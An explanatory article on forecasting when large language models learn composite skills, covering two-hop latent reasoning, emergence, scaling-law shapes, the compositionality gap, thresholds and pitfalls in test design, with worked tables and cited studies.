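# Forecasting when large pretrained models learn to combine skills

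## What a forecast of a combined skill predicts

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. It acquires abilities that nobody programmed, including some that combine other abilities. One question in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A model may give Tesla's age correctly (86) and name element 86 correctly (radon), but still get the combined question wrong when it has to answer immediately. Forecasting the combined skill means predicting how much data, how large a model or how much training it will take for a model to answer the combined question correctly.

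Each of the two lookups is a component skill, an ability that a harder task requires and that testers can check separately. The joined question is a composite task because it requires both. Researchers call each step a hop, so this is a two-hop question. They call it latent reasoning when a model reaches the answer without writing intermediate steps. A model shows compositional generalization when it succeeds on combinations that were absent from its training data, though each part was present.

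A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about a single fact, such as a person's birthday, but only about 1% of questions that combined two, such as the birthday of a person's friend. A model six times as large did no better. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught invented facts to much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that they too could recall each fact but answered the combined questions at chance level. Those models could, however, combine two invented facts that had appeared in the same training document, or an invented fact with a real one from their original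 training. The ability to combine real facts has clearly grown. Greenblatt's two-hop score was 9.7% for GPT-4 (2023) and 60% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025), or 46% without the filler text Greenblatt added to the prompt.

### What grows during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. A model is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. The training program feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Developers specify this procedure but discover what the resulting model can do only afterwards, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

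The usual measure of progress is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over a large amount of text. If the model gives the true token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69; at one quarter, the loss is 1.39. Because text is partly unpredictable, even a perfect model would have an average loss above zero. Excess loss is a model's average loss minus that of a perfect model.

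Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which for standard models is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The largest runs in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10²² operations, and each cost roughly 100,000 dollars. The researchers then tested their models on a very simple two-hop puzzle. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of those other people was born. When the prompt stated the birth year directly, models of every size were right at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop version, where guessing scores 33%, every model with 1.3 or 3 billion parameters scored within five points of guessing, and the best 8-billion-parameter models reached about 50%. A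 developer who had tested only the smaller models would have seen the loss fall but no sign of the skill.

### Power laws, log-linear trends and S-curves

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a constant multiplies the output by a constant. For excess loss E and compute C, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the form

E = a · C^(−b)

If b is 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by 0.79, and a thousandfold increase halves it. A scaling law is a fitted formula of any shape that links loss or performance to model size, data or compute.

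In a log-linear trend, multiplying the input by a constant adds a constant to the output:

y = a + b · log₁₀ n

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied models that link images and text. They counted the training examples in which each of 4,029 concepts occurs. Across 34 models, performance on a concept rose by about the same amount each time the number of examples containing it grew tenfold.

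A logistic curve is S-shaped. With x as the logarithm of the amount of data or compute, it reads

y = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where f is the floor that guessing gives, c the ceiling, m the midpoint and k the steepness. The table sets the three side by side for an invented skill. The power law has b = 0.1, the log-linear trend gains 38 points per tenfold increase, and the logistic curve runs from 0 to 100% with its midpoint at 10,000 examples and k = 2.

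| Training examples | Excess loss (power law) | Accuracy (log-linear) | Accuracy (logistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | −26% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 12% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 88% | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 126% | 98% |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the two accuracy columns are hard to tell apart. At 1,000,000 examples the straight line reaches 126%, which is impossible, so any real accuracy curve must bend before then. A power law for excess loss avoids this problem because it approaches zero without crossing it.

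The straight line also misleads at the bottom. A line through the first two logistic values, 2% and 12%, predicts 22% at 10,000 examples, where the curve gives 50%. Fitting a logistic curve does not fully solve this, because the early values are almost no help in estimating the ceiling. A skill that will stall at 40% can start with 2% and 10%, which is very hard to distinguish from 2% and 12% in noisy data. Not every task follows an S-curve, either. Hu and colleagues note that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse, and they doubt that one simple formula covers them all.

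### Emergence and the emergence point

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Typically, scores stay near random guessing up to some scale and then climb well above it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models began to solve a set of short arithmetic problems, such as three-digit addition, at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations for the same problems. Wei and colleagues therefore stress that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data, for example, may lower it. They also held that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, though researchers dispute how much of the suddenness comes from scoring that gives no partial credit.

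A forecaster needs a narrower term, the emergence point of a task. This is the scale, amount of data or training step at which accuracy on the task first passes a stated threshold, whether the rise is sudden or gradual, expected or not. The emergence point depends heavily on the threshold. On the logistic curve in the table, accuracy reaches 50% at 10,000 examples and 90% at about 125,000.

The accuracy that counts as having learned a skill also has to be the same for every model. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The tasks emerged in much the same order across models when emergence meant reaching a fixed accuracy, but the agreement dropped substantially when it meant reaching a set fraction of each model's own best score. They suspect that a weak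 model can reach a fraction of its own low maximum early, without being able to do the task in any useful sense.

### Data, size and training steps

"When will the skill appear?" can be a question about data, about model size or compute, or about the progress of a single run.

A forecaster using the data axis has to specify whether it measures the total number of tokens, the number of times each component occurs, or the number of examples of the combination itself, because these can have very different effects. When Karmim and colleagues added two-hop text about some of their invented people, the models answered up to 76% of new two-hop questions about those people but stayed at about 1% for everyone else.

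The birth-year puzzle shows a typical pattern as model size increases, with no visible ability at 3 billion parameters and some at 8 billion. Size and compute usually grow together, but not always. Wei and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but a similar compute budget. A forecast based on parameters would separate these two models much more than one based on compute.

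During a single training run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests each one. Liu and colleagues had a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens, so they could tell when the model learned a composite task, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", only to within that interval.

Chance also makes it harder to predict when a skill will emerge. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten runs at each of five model sizes, each run with a different random initialization. Among runs of the same size, the ability to continue a simple repeated sequence emerged at widely different training steps. It never emerged in some runs of the smaller models, but it emerged in all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes. Even a perfect prediction of the average step would have missed most of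 these runs, so a forecast of when a skill will emerge has to give a range of steps and, for small models, a probability that the skill emerges at all.

### Fits to existing models and forecasts of new ones

Papers in this field often use "predict" for a cross-sectional fit, meaning a trend fitted across concepts, tasks or models that already exist. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is an example. The researchers tested CLIP models, which match images with captions, on items whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. For each item they took the geometric mean of the objects' concept frequencies, so that an object seen 100 times and one seen a million times give a mean of 10,000. The rate of retrieving the right match rose steadily with the logarithm of this mean,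 and in the best models it flattened as it approached 100%.

This is strong evidence of regularity, but the models were already trained when the line was fitted. The fit shows which combinations a given model handles better, but not how well a model trained on ten times the data would do. Wiedemer and colleagues present it as a first step towards forecasting when such abilities "will be unlocked", which seems right.

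A forward forecast is a prediction fixed before anyone tests the model or checkpoint it concerns. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao hypothesized that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps, and turned the idea into a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*. To count, a model had to give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. It had to be recognizably a transformer, the standard design for language models, and it could not write out any working or train on similar puzzles. The deadline was 2026. An undated snapshot of the market puts the chance at 49%. Greenblatt later ran the question on Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Greenblatt judged that Gao's prediction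 was wrong, and the verdict was clear because Gao had fixed the terms three years earlier.

### Lead time, calibration and false alarms

A complete forecast includes a task, an accuracy threshold, an axis, an interval and a lead time, which is the time between issuing the forecast and the ability appearing. Gao's question includes most of these, but its axis is calendar time, which mixes the effects of data, model size and training steps with those of company budgets.

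Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, made equally complete forecasts within single training runs of tiny two-layer models that learned an artificial language. The forecasts were of induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction builds on a simpler component of the network that attends to the preceding token, and Howe's rule raises an alarm when that component's score passes a set value.

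| Part of the forecast | Gao's question | Howe's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Add two recalled numbers without written steps | Continue a repeated sequence |
| Threshold | Correct answer in the model's most probable output | An advantage of 2 units of loss on repeated text, at two tests in a row |
| Axis | Calendar date | Step within one run |
| Interval | Before 2026 | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm |
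| Lead time | Up to three years | 975 steps (median of 30 runs) |

A forecast differs from a detection in its lead time. Howe's alarm ranked those 30 runs almost exactly in the order in which induction later appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the loss ranked them equally well, but it went off a median of only 50 steps ahead, when the ability was already appearing. That is too late for a developer who wants to change the run.

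Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, 90% intervals should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Howe kept the rule unchanged and tested it on ten new runs of a wider model and ten on a different artificial language. The intervals contained the outcome in all ten runs of the wider model and in nine of the ten on the new language. Ten runs are a small test, because a rule whose intervals really hold three times in four would still score nine or ten about a quarter of the time. Hu and colleagues had many more cases. Their system observes the first fifth of a training run and predicts later accuracy on 66 tasks. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the outcomes, so it was slightly overconfident. Intervals also need to be narrow enough to be useful, since a range from 0 to 100% accuracy always contains the outcome.

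A false alarm is a forecast that an ability will arrive in a run where it never does. Measuring the false alarm rate requires runs in which the ability fails to appear, and Howe had to create them, for instance by removing all repetition from the training text so that the model had no reason to learn induction. Ten such runs produced no false alarms. Howe then built a language in which attending to the preceding token is useful even without induction, and blocked induction in ten more runs. All ten produced false alarms, because the model learned to attend to the preceding token even though it could not learn induction. Karmim's models similarly learned the single facts but failed to combine them. When Howe also required a second sign, some early improvement on the repeated text itself, the false alarms fell to zero.

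## Building a test that measures combination

Howe was able to recognize a false alarm by measuring the combined skill separately from its component. Every forecast of a composite task needs a test that does this. Before running any model, the tester names the component skills, prepares a test of each one alone, builds the composite task and shows that the combination is new to the model. The tester also writes down the score that guessing would give and the accuracy that will count as success, because both are easy to adjust after seeing the results.

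Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, ran a small test of this kind. The two component operations were capitalizing a word marked with an asterisk and swapping two words inside parentheses. The prompt gave solved examples of each operation alone, followed by a query that needed both, so that "( * bell * ford )" should become "FORD BELL". They also ran a version in which the solved examples combined the two operations. This version gives a ceiling, since it shows whether the model can do the combined task at all after seeing examples of it. The table gives results for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

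| Composite task | One skill alone | Other skill alone | Combined | Combined, after combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize words and swap them | 100% | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Capitalize a word and add one to a number | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Apply two arithmetic rules in turn | 43% | 90% | 1% | 12% |

The capitalizing and swapping task gives the clearest evidence of a failure to combine, because the model had both skills and could do the joint task after seeing it done. The arithmetic result looks worse but is less informative, because the model was weak at one rule and mostly failed even when given combined examples.

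A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model has a component skill. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models on the dates and order of historical events. They counted a fact as known only if the model answered correctly across several wordings, and they also required a correct answer to the exact sub-question. Dropping the check on wording raised the measured rate of failure to combine by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Without that check, some gaps in knowledge were counted as failures to combine.

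Wrong answers are also worth keeping because they can show why a model failed. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reused Xu's tasks and found that models often performed only one of the two operations. Adding more examples of the single skills made this worse. Llama 13B's average accuracy on combined queries fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each single skill rose from 2 to 30. A model can therefore score badly because it did not recognize that the query called for both skills, rather than because it cannot combine them.

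### Showing that the combination is new

Searching the training corpus is the most direct check, and researchers used it to build the CLIP test sets of unseen object pairs. The search requires access to the corpus, which most leading developers keep secret. It can also miss a combination that appears in other words or in another language. Balesni and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about memorization from real facts because they consider it so difficult to filter an entire pretraining corpus.

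A smaller body of training data is easier to control. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to translate requests into computer commands. In one dataset, the training requests concerned either calendar events or the structure of an organization, with at most 32 examples that mixed the two. The test requests needed both, as in scheduling a meeting "with my team". The smallest model, with 60 million parameters, correctly looked up the team's members, but one with 11 billion created an event called "Team Meeting" instead. On most of the datasets, larger fine-tuned models did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, or did worse. Larger models did do better when they learned from examples in the prompt. The models date from 2022, but the method is still useful. Its weakness is that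 the researchers controlled only the fine-tuning data, and the models had already been trained on a great deal of web text.

Inventing the entities rules out earlier exposure to the answer. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 sets of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. But a test that uses only invented facts can miss a model's ability to combine separately learned facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, yet after learning that an invented Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, they could often identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

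Karmim and colleagues trained models from scratch on text about invented people. This avoids mixing new facts with old ones, but makes the training text unlike natural text. They leave open whether related facts that occur together in long natural documents could teach a model to combine them. Xu and colleagues invented symbols instead of facts, which makes the task unfamiliar while keeping the underlying skills familiar. However, the model also has to work out what the symbols mean, and may fail at that step.

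A tester can show that most combinations of skills are new to a model by counting, without searching its training data. Suppose the tester lists 1,000 language skills, such as using a metaphor or answering an objection, and asks for a short text that shows five of them chosen at random. There are about 8 trillion possible sets of five. A training corpus of 1 trillion tokens has room for 10 billion passages of 100 tokens, so if each passage shows one set, more than 99.8% of the sets never occur. Skill-Mix, a test of combined language skills, relies on this kind of argument.

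The argument fails for pairs, because a thousand skills form only about 500,000 pairs and the same corpus could contain each pair 20,000 times. The argument also depends on how many skills each passage shows. A passage with ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 10 billion such passages could cover nearly a third of all the sets. The tester also needs to pick skills at random, because writers are most likely to have already combined skills that go together naturally. Finally, a new set of five may be a familiar set of four with one skill added, so the number of unseen sets can greatly overstate how much new combining the test requires.

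### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, a measure that separates missing knowledge from failure to combine it. The gap is the share of composite questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers every part correctly. The table shows the calculation for two invented models given the same 1,000 two-hop questions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
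|---|---|---|
| Both parts right, joined question right | 120 | 320 |
| Both parts right, joined question wrong | 180 | 480 |
| A part wrong, joined question right | 10 | 10 |
| A part wrong, joined question wrong | 690 | 190 |
| Accuracy on the joined question | 13% | 33% |
| Compositionality gap | 180/300 = 60% | 480/800 = 60% |

The larger model's accuracy is two and a half times as high, but only because it knows more facts. When it knows both facts, it fails to join them as often as the smaller model does. Dividing the failures by all 1,000 questions, instead of by those where the model knows both facts, would give 18% for the smaller model and 48% for the larger, which would make the larger model seem much worse at combining. Each model also got ten joined questions right without knowing both parts, which gives a rough idea of how often guessing or a shortcut produces a correct answer.

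Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models with questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. They measured how often a model answered each sub-question correctly but got the combined question wrong. This gap persisted in larger models, up to 175 billion parameters, and Karmim and colleagues still cite the result as evidence that size alone does not close it.

Later measurements are less discouraging. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested a wide range of models on 100 examples from each of four tasks, such as naming the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), and from 74% to 49% between OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The improvement slowed with size, and the gap was no smaller in Llama 3's 405-billion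 model than in its 70-billion one. So the gap does shrink with scale, but these few results do not show whether it would ever close.

Gaps measured by different tests should not be plotted on one curve. Khandelwal and Pavlick found gaps from 20% to 100%, depending on the task, for a single Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 18% on two-hop questions whose parts the models could answer. Greenblatt's two-hop scores measure plain accuracy, so some of their rise since GPT-4 may come from newer models knowing more of the facts.

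### Whether the model may write intermediate steps

A model that is allowed to write down "Hay" before recalling Hay's birthplace has to answer two easy questions in a row. The fine-tuned models of Balesni and colleagues did well on unseen joined questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but scored at chance when they had to answer immediately. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's test, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, had a gap of 18%. Those two models differ in other ways too, but Yu and colleagues saw failures fall to between a third and a fifth when they switched written reasoning on. The same task can therefore have two very different emergence points, so a forecast can't be scored unless it specifies whether the model may reason in writing.

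Latent reasoning is still worth testing in models that normally write out their reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model able to take two hops within each written step could in principle reason twice as deep in the same number of steps.

The rule against written reasoning can be hard to enforce. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt began the model's answer for it and marked a response wrong if it came back with reasoning. Greenblatt thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned anyway and the service didn't return the text, which would make the scores too high.

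Other details of the prompt also affect the results. Gao had also asked a harder question: which element's atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube? Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 20% of the time, but 80% when the prompt also included a meaningless count from 1 to 300. On the birth-year puzzle, the 8-billion-parameter models' advantage over guessing mostly vanished when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. A tester who can choose the prompt after testing can put the emergence point almost anywhere between these results.

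### Guesses, shortcuts and memorized answers

Guessing is the simplest source of false success. Yu and colleagues compared three models that had similar knowledge of the relevant facts. On questions about the order of two events, the models failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. A coin toss would also fail about half the time, so the 47% figure doesn't show a partly formed ability. Each figure comes from 25 questions or fewer, which is too few to distinguish the weakest model from one that guesses.

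Testing a model repeatedly raises the chance that it passes by guessing. On 100 questions with three options each, a guesser averages 33% but scores above 41% about one time in 25. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints of a model that only guesses, and the guesses are independent, at least one checkpoint will more likely than not score above 41%. A developer who defines emergence as the first pass would then record a skill the model does not have. Raising the threshold or requiring several passes in a row reduces this risk. In one version of their study of emergence order, Liu and colleagues required 80% accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints.

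For questions with open answers, the score from guessing is less obvious, because a model can learn which answers are common. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Balesni and colleagues instead compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on answers shuffled between questions, and found the two nearly identical throughout training. This is stronger evidence of failure than low accuracy alone, since partial progress would probably have lowered the loss on the correct answers before it raised accuracy.

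A shortcut leads to the right answer without using both components. In one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the model has to identify where a product's maker has its headquarters. Their example is the Toyota Alphard, made by Toyota, which is based in the city of Toyota. A model could answer correctly by copying the first word of the question. Changing one component while keeping the rest of the question the same is a good way to catch this, because a model that combines the two should change its answer accordingly.

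Memorized answers are harder to detect. The question of who married the performer of "Imagine" takes two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono, but plenty of text mentions the song and Ono together, so a model may have learned that link directly. Greenblatt reduced this risk by joining facts that nobody has a reason to connect, for example by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium).

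Looking inside a model can help show whether it combines skills, but it does not settle the question. Khandelwal and Pavlick translated the internal state of a Llama 3 model, layer by layer, into the words it most resembled. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared in intermediate layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not. The name's absence is consistent with a direct, memorized link from film to year, but the name may have been present in a form the method cannot read.

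### Fixed and relative thresholds

Models can rank in opposite orders under a fixed threshold, such as 50% for every model, and a relative one, such as half of each model's own best score. These invented scores on one task give an example.

| Training tokens | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2% | 5% |
| 200 billion | 6% | 30% |
| 300 billion | 9% | 60% |
| 400 billion | 10% | 90% |

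Model A's best score is 10%, so it passes the relative threshold, half its best score, at 200 billion tokens, with an accuracy of 6%. Model B has to reach 45% and doesn't do so until 300 billion tokens. By this threshold, A learned the task first. By a fixed threshold of 50%, B learned it at 300 billion tokens and A never did, which describes the models' abilities much better.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of threshold matters by correlating the order in which tasks emerge in different models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50%, and 0.79 with their stricter rule of 80% at three checkpoints in a row. It fell to 0.53 and 0.50 with thresholds of 50% and 80% of each model's best score, and was below 0.1 for the least similar pairs of models.

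A relative threshold has a further drawback for a forward forecast, because nobody knows a model's best score until training ends. A fixed threshold can be applied at every checkpoint, but it needs an adjustment for guessing when tasks differ in format. If g is the guessing level and a the accuracy, the share of the possible improvement that the model has achieved is

s = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With three options, 50% accuracy gives a guessing-corrected score of s = 0.25. A model needs 67% accuracy on that task to get the same s as a model with 50% accuracy on open questions, where g is close to zero.

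## Forecasting from accuracy on the component skills

The simplest forecast of a composite task multiplies the model's accuracies on the components. Suppose a task needs k component skills, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets all of them right with probability

C = p × p × … × p = p^k

If the accuracies differ, C is their product, so two skills at 90% and 60% give 54%. The product rule is attractive because developers can often measure accuracy on the components in models still too weak to do the composite task.

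| Accuracy on each component | Two components, all right | Five components, all right | Ten components, all right | Average number wrong out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 0.5 |

Suppose accuracy on each component skill rises 20 points with every tenfold increase in training data. Accuracy on a task that needs five of these skills might then rise from 3% to 17% with the first increase and to 59% with the second. A developer who had seen only the first two scores on the task would have little reason to expect the third.

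The five-component task passes 50% when p is about 0.87. Near that point, each point of error in p moves the forecast by almost three points. If the components are at 84% or 90% instead of 87%, the composite accuracy is 42% or 59%. Errors of this size are common, since a score of 87% on a 100-question test has a standard error of 3.4 points. A tester needs about 480 questions to get a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points. Errors in five separate tests partly cancel out, but a trend that overestimates one component may well overestimate all five.

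The rule makes two assumptions, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states for tasks with two parts. The model must be as likely to get each part right inside the composite task as alone, and its successes on the two parts must be independent within each attempt. The paper also gives an example of how the rule is easily misapplied when a model has several attempts. If a model gets each part right half the time and has two attempts, it has a 0.75 chance of solving each part at least once. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.56, but the chance that at least one attempt gets both parts right is only 0.44. A forecaster should therefore multiply single-attempt accuracies first and allow for repeated attempts afterwards.

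The product of the component accuracies is too low when errors fall on the same problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of ten components with 90% accuracy each. If all the errors fall on the same tenth of the problems, the model gets 90% of the problems fully right, compared with 35% if the errors are independent. If no two errors fall on the same problem, it gets none fully right. For five components at 87%, overall accuracy can be anywhere from 35% to 87%, even if every component works as well inside the task as it does alone.

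### A sudden rise in an image model

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied how a small diffusion model learns to combine skills during training. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The images varied in three attributes, shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), which made eight possible classes. The researchers arranged these classes as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one attribute. They call this a concept graph, and the number of attributes in which two classes differ is their concept distance.

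The 5,000 training pictures came from four classes: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. These are enough to show what changing each attribute does. Three of the unseen classes, such as large blue triangles, are at distance 1 from the nearest training class, and small blue triangles are at distance 2. The model received each request as three binary digits, so it could not fail by misinterpreting a sentence.

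To score the pictures, the researchers trained three simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize shape, colour and size. A picture's score was the product of the probabilities that the probes gave to the requested shape, colour and size. If each probe were at chance, the score would be one eighth.

The model learned the training classes first, then the classes at distance 1 around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It learned the small blue triangle around epoch 40, when the score for that class rose suddenly. By epoch 4 it had learned to draw rough shapes and sizes, but it still tended to draw unfamiliar combinations in red, the most common colour in training. Progress looked smooth when the researchers added the three probe results instead of multiplying them. When they included a fourth attribute, background colour, the model still learned the classes in the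 same order by distance.

This experiment supports the multiplicative explanation, but less directly than the paper's title suggests. The score is defined as a product of its components, and the late jump came mainly from one of them, colour. The model could draw large blue circles well before it could draw small blue triangles. Multiplying the accuracies on the training classes would therefore have predicted small blue triangles too early, because the model could produce blue in familiar pictures before it could do so in new ones.

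Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for the timing. If a model has probability q of learning each of n skills at every training step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all of them by step t is

P(t) = (1 − (1 − q)^t)^n

With q = 5%, this probability passes 50% at step 14 for one skill, step 40 for five and step 53 for ten. Each added skill delays the combination less than the one before. The formula assumes all the skills are equally easy to learn, but in the experiment colour took much longer than the others.

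The choice of training pictures also mattered. When the only small shapes in training were triangles, the model drew small triangles even when the researchers asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on additional classes did not fix this. In a test on photographs of faces that varied in gender, smiling and hair colour, the order of learning only partly followed concept distance, and the model learned one unseen combination before the training classes. Okawa and colleagues caution against applying their findings directly to large models.

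### Whether the jump comes from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities come from the choice of score. Suppose a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of a correct token, e^(−loss), then rises smoothly. If the answer is L tokens long and the test requires an exact match, accuracy is roughly that probability to the power L. This is the product rule applied to tokens instead of skills. For a five-token answer, the table above shows exact-match accuracy rising from 3% to 17% to 59% while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves.

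They tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. Using more test questions also showed that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, performed above chance. The product rule explains why small tests miss this. If a model is 30% accurate on each part of a five-part task, its accuracy on the whole task is 0.24%, so it will usually get none of 100 test questions right.

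Schaeffer and colleagues then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claims came from two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no credit for a nearly correct choice. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image models by counting a result as correct only if the model classified several images in a row correctly. They did not rule out real jumps. For forecasting, they advised using a continuous score, or a very large test if the score has to be all-or-nothing.

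A continuous score helps only if it measures progress on the task. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) points out that for 10 + 11 = 21, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit and get the same partial credit, although 22 is much closer. Composite tasks have a similar problem. If the task is to capitalize two words and swap them, partial credit for capitalizing will rise as that skill improves, even if the model never learns to do both.

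The trend in some continuous scores also changes sharply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese. Accuracy stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability the models assigned to the correct answer also began to rise at about that point. The Brier score, which measures the squared error in the models' probabilities, had already been improving somewhat but improved faster from about the same point.

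*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found another kind of jump in models that learn addition. Models trained from different random seeds fell into two clusters when tested on numbers of unfamiliar length. The clusters remained even with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. A smooth average over such runs would reflect how many of them had learned the skill, but few individual models would score near it.

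Other objections are weaker. Wei and colleagues had already reported that abilities on three text-generation tasks looked emergent under partial-credit scores, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a model's wording with a reference answer. However, simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues showed that BLEU and a version of ROUGE can fall sharply after a small rise in the error rate. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. The formula gives four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% an emergence score of 8.5, below the threshold for emergence despite the final jump of 70 points.

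The evidence therefore supports both kinds of jump, and a forecaster can often find out which kind a task has by raising the accuracy per token or per component to the right power and comparing the result with the exact-match scores of existing models. If they match, the product rule is a reasonable basis for a forecast. If they don't, smooth progress on the components may be little help in predicting performance on the composite task. Either way, the jump in exact-match accuracy matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right.

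### Testing the two assumptions

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested whether models stay accurate when one prompt contains several unrelated questions. They gave each model only questions that it had answered correctly in three out of three attempts. Accuracy fell by more than the error rates on single questions would predict. Even Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points per question when it had to answer ten graduate-level science questions at once. If accuracy on each question fell from 99% to 92%, the chance of getting all ten right would drop from 90% to 43%, assuming independent errors.

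The models wrote less reasoning for each question when there were more questions. In the median case, reasoning per question was roughly proportional to k^(−0.54) for k questions, so a model with ten questions used about 29% as much reasoning on each as it would have on that question alone. The loss was greatest on questions that normally needed long reasoning, and two sets of questions that needed little reasoning showed none. No question depended on the answer to another, so the experiment measures the effect of a heavier workload, not a failure to pass information from one skill to the next.

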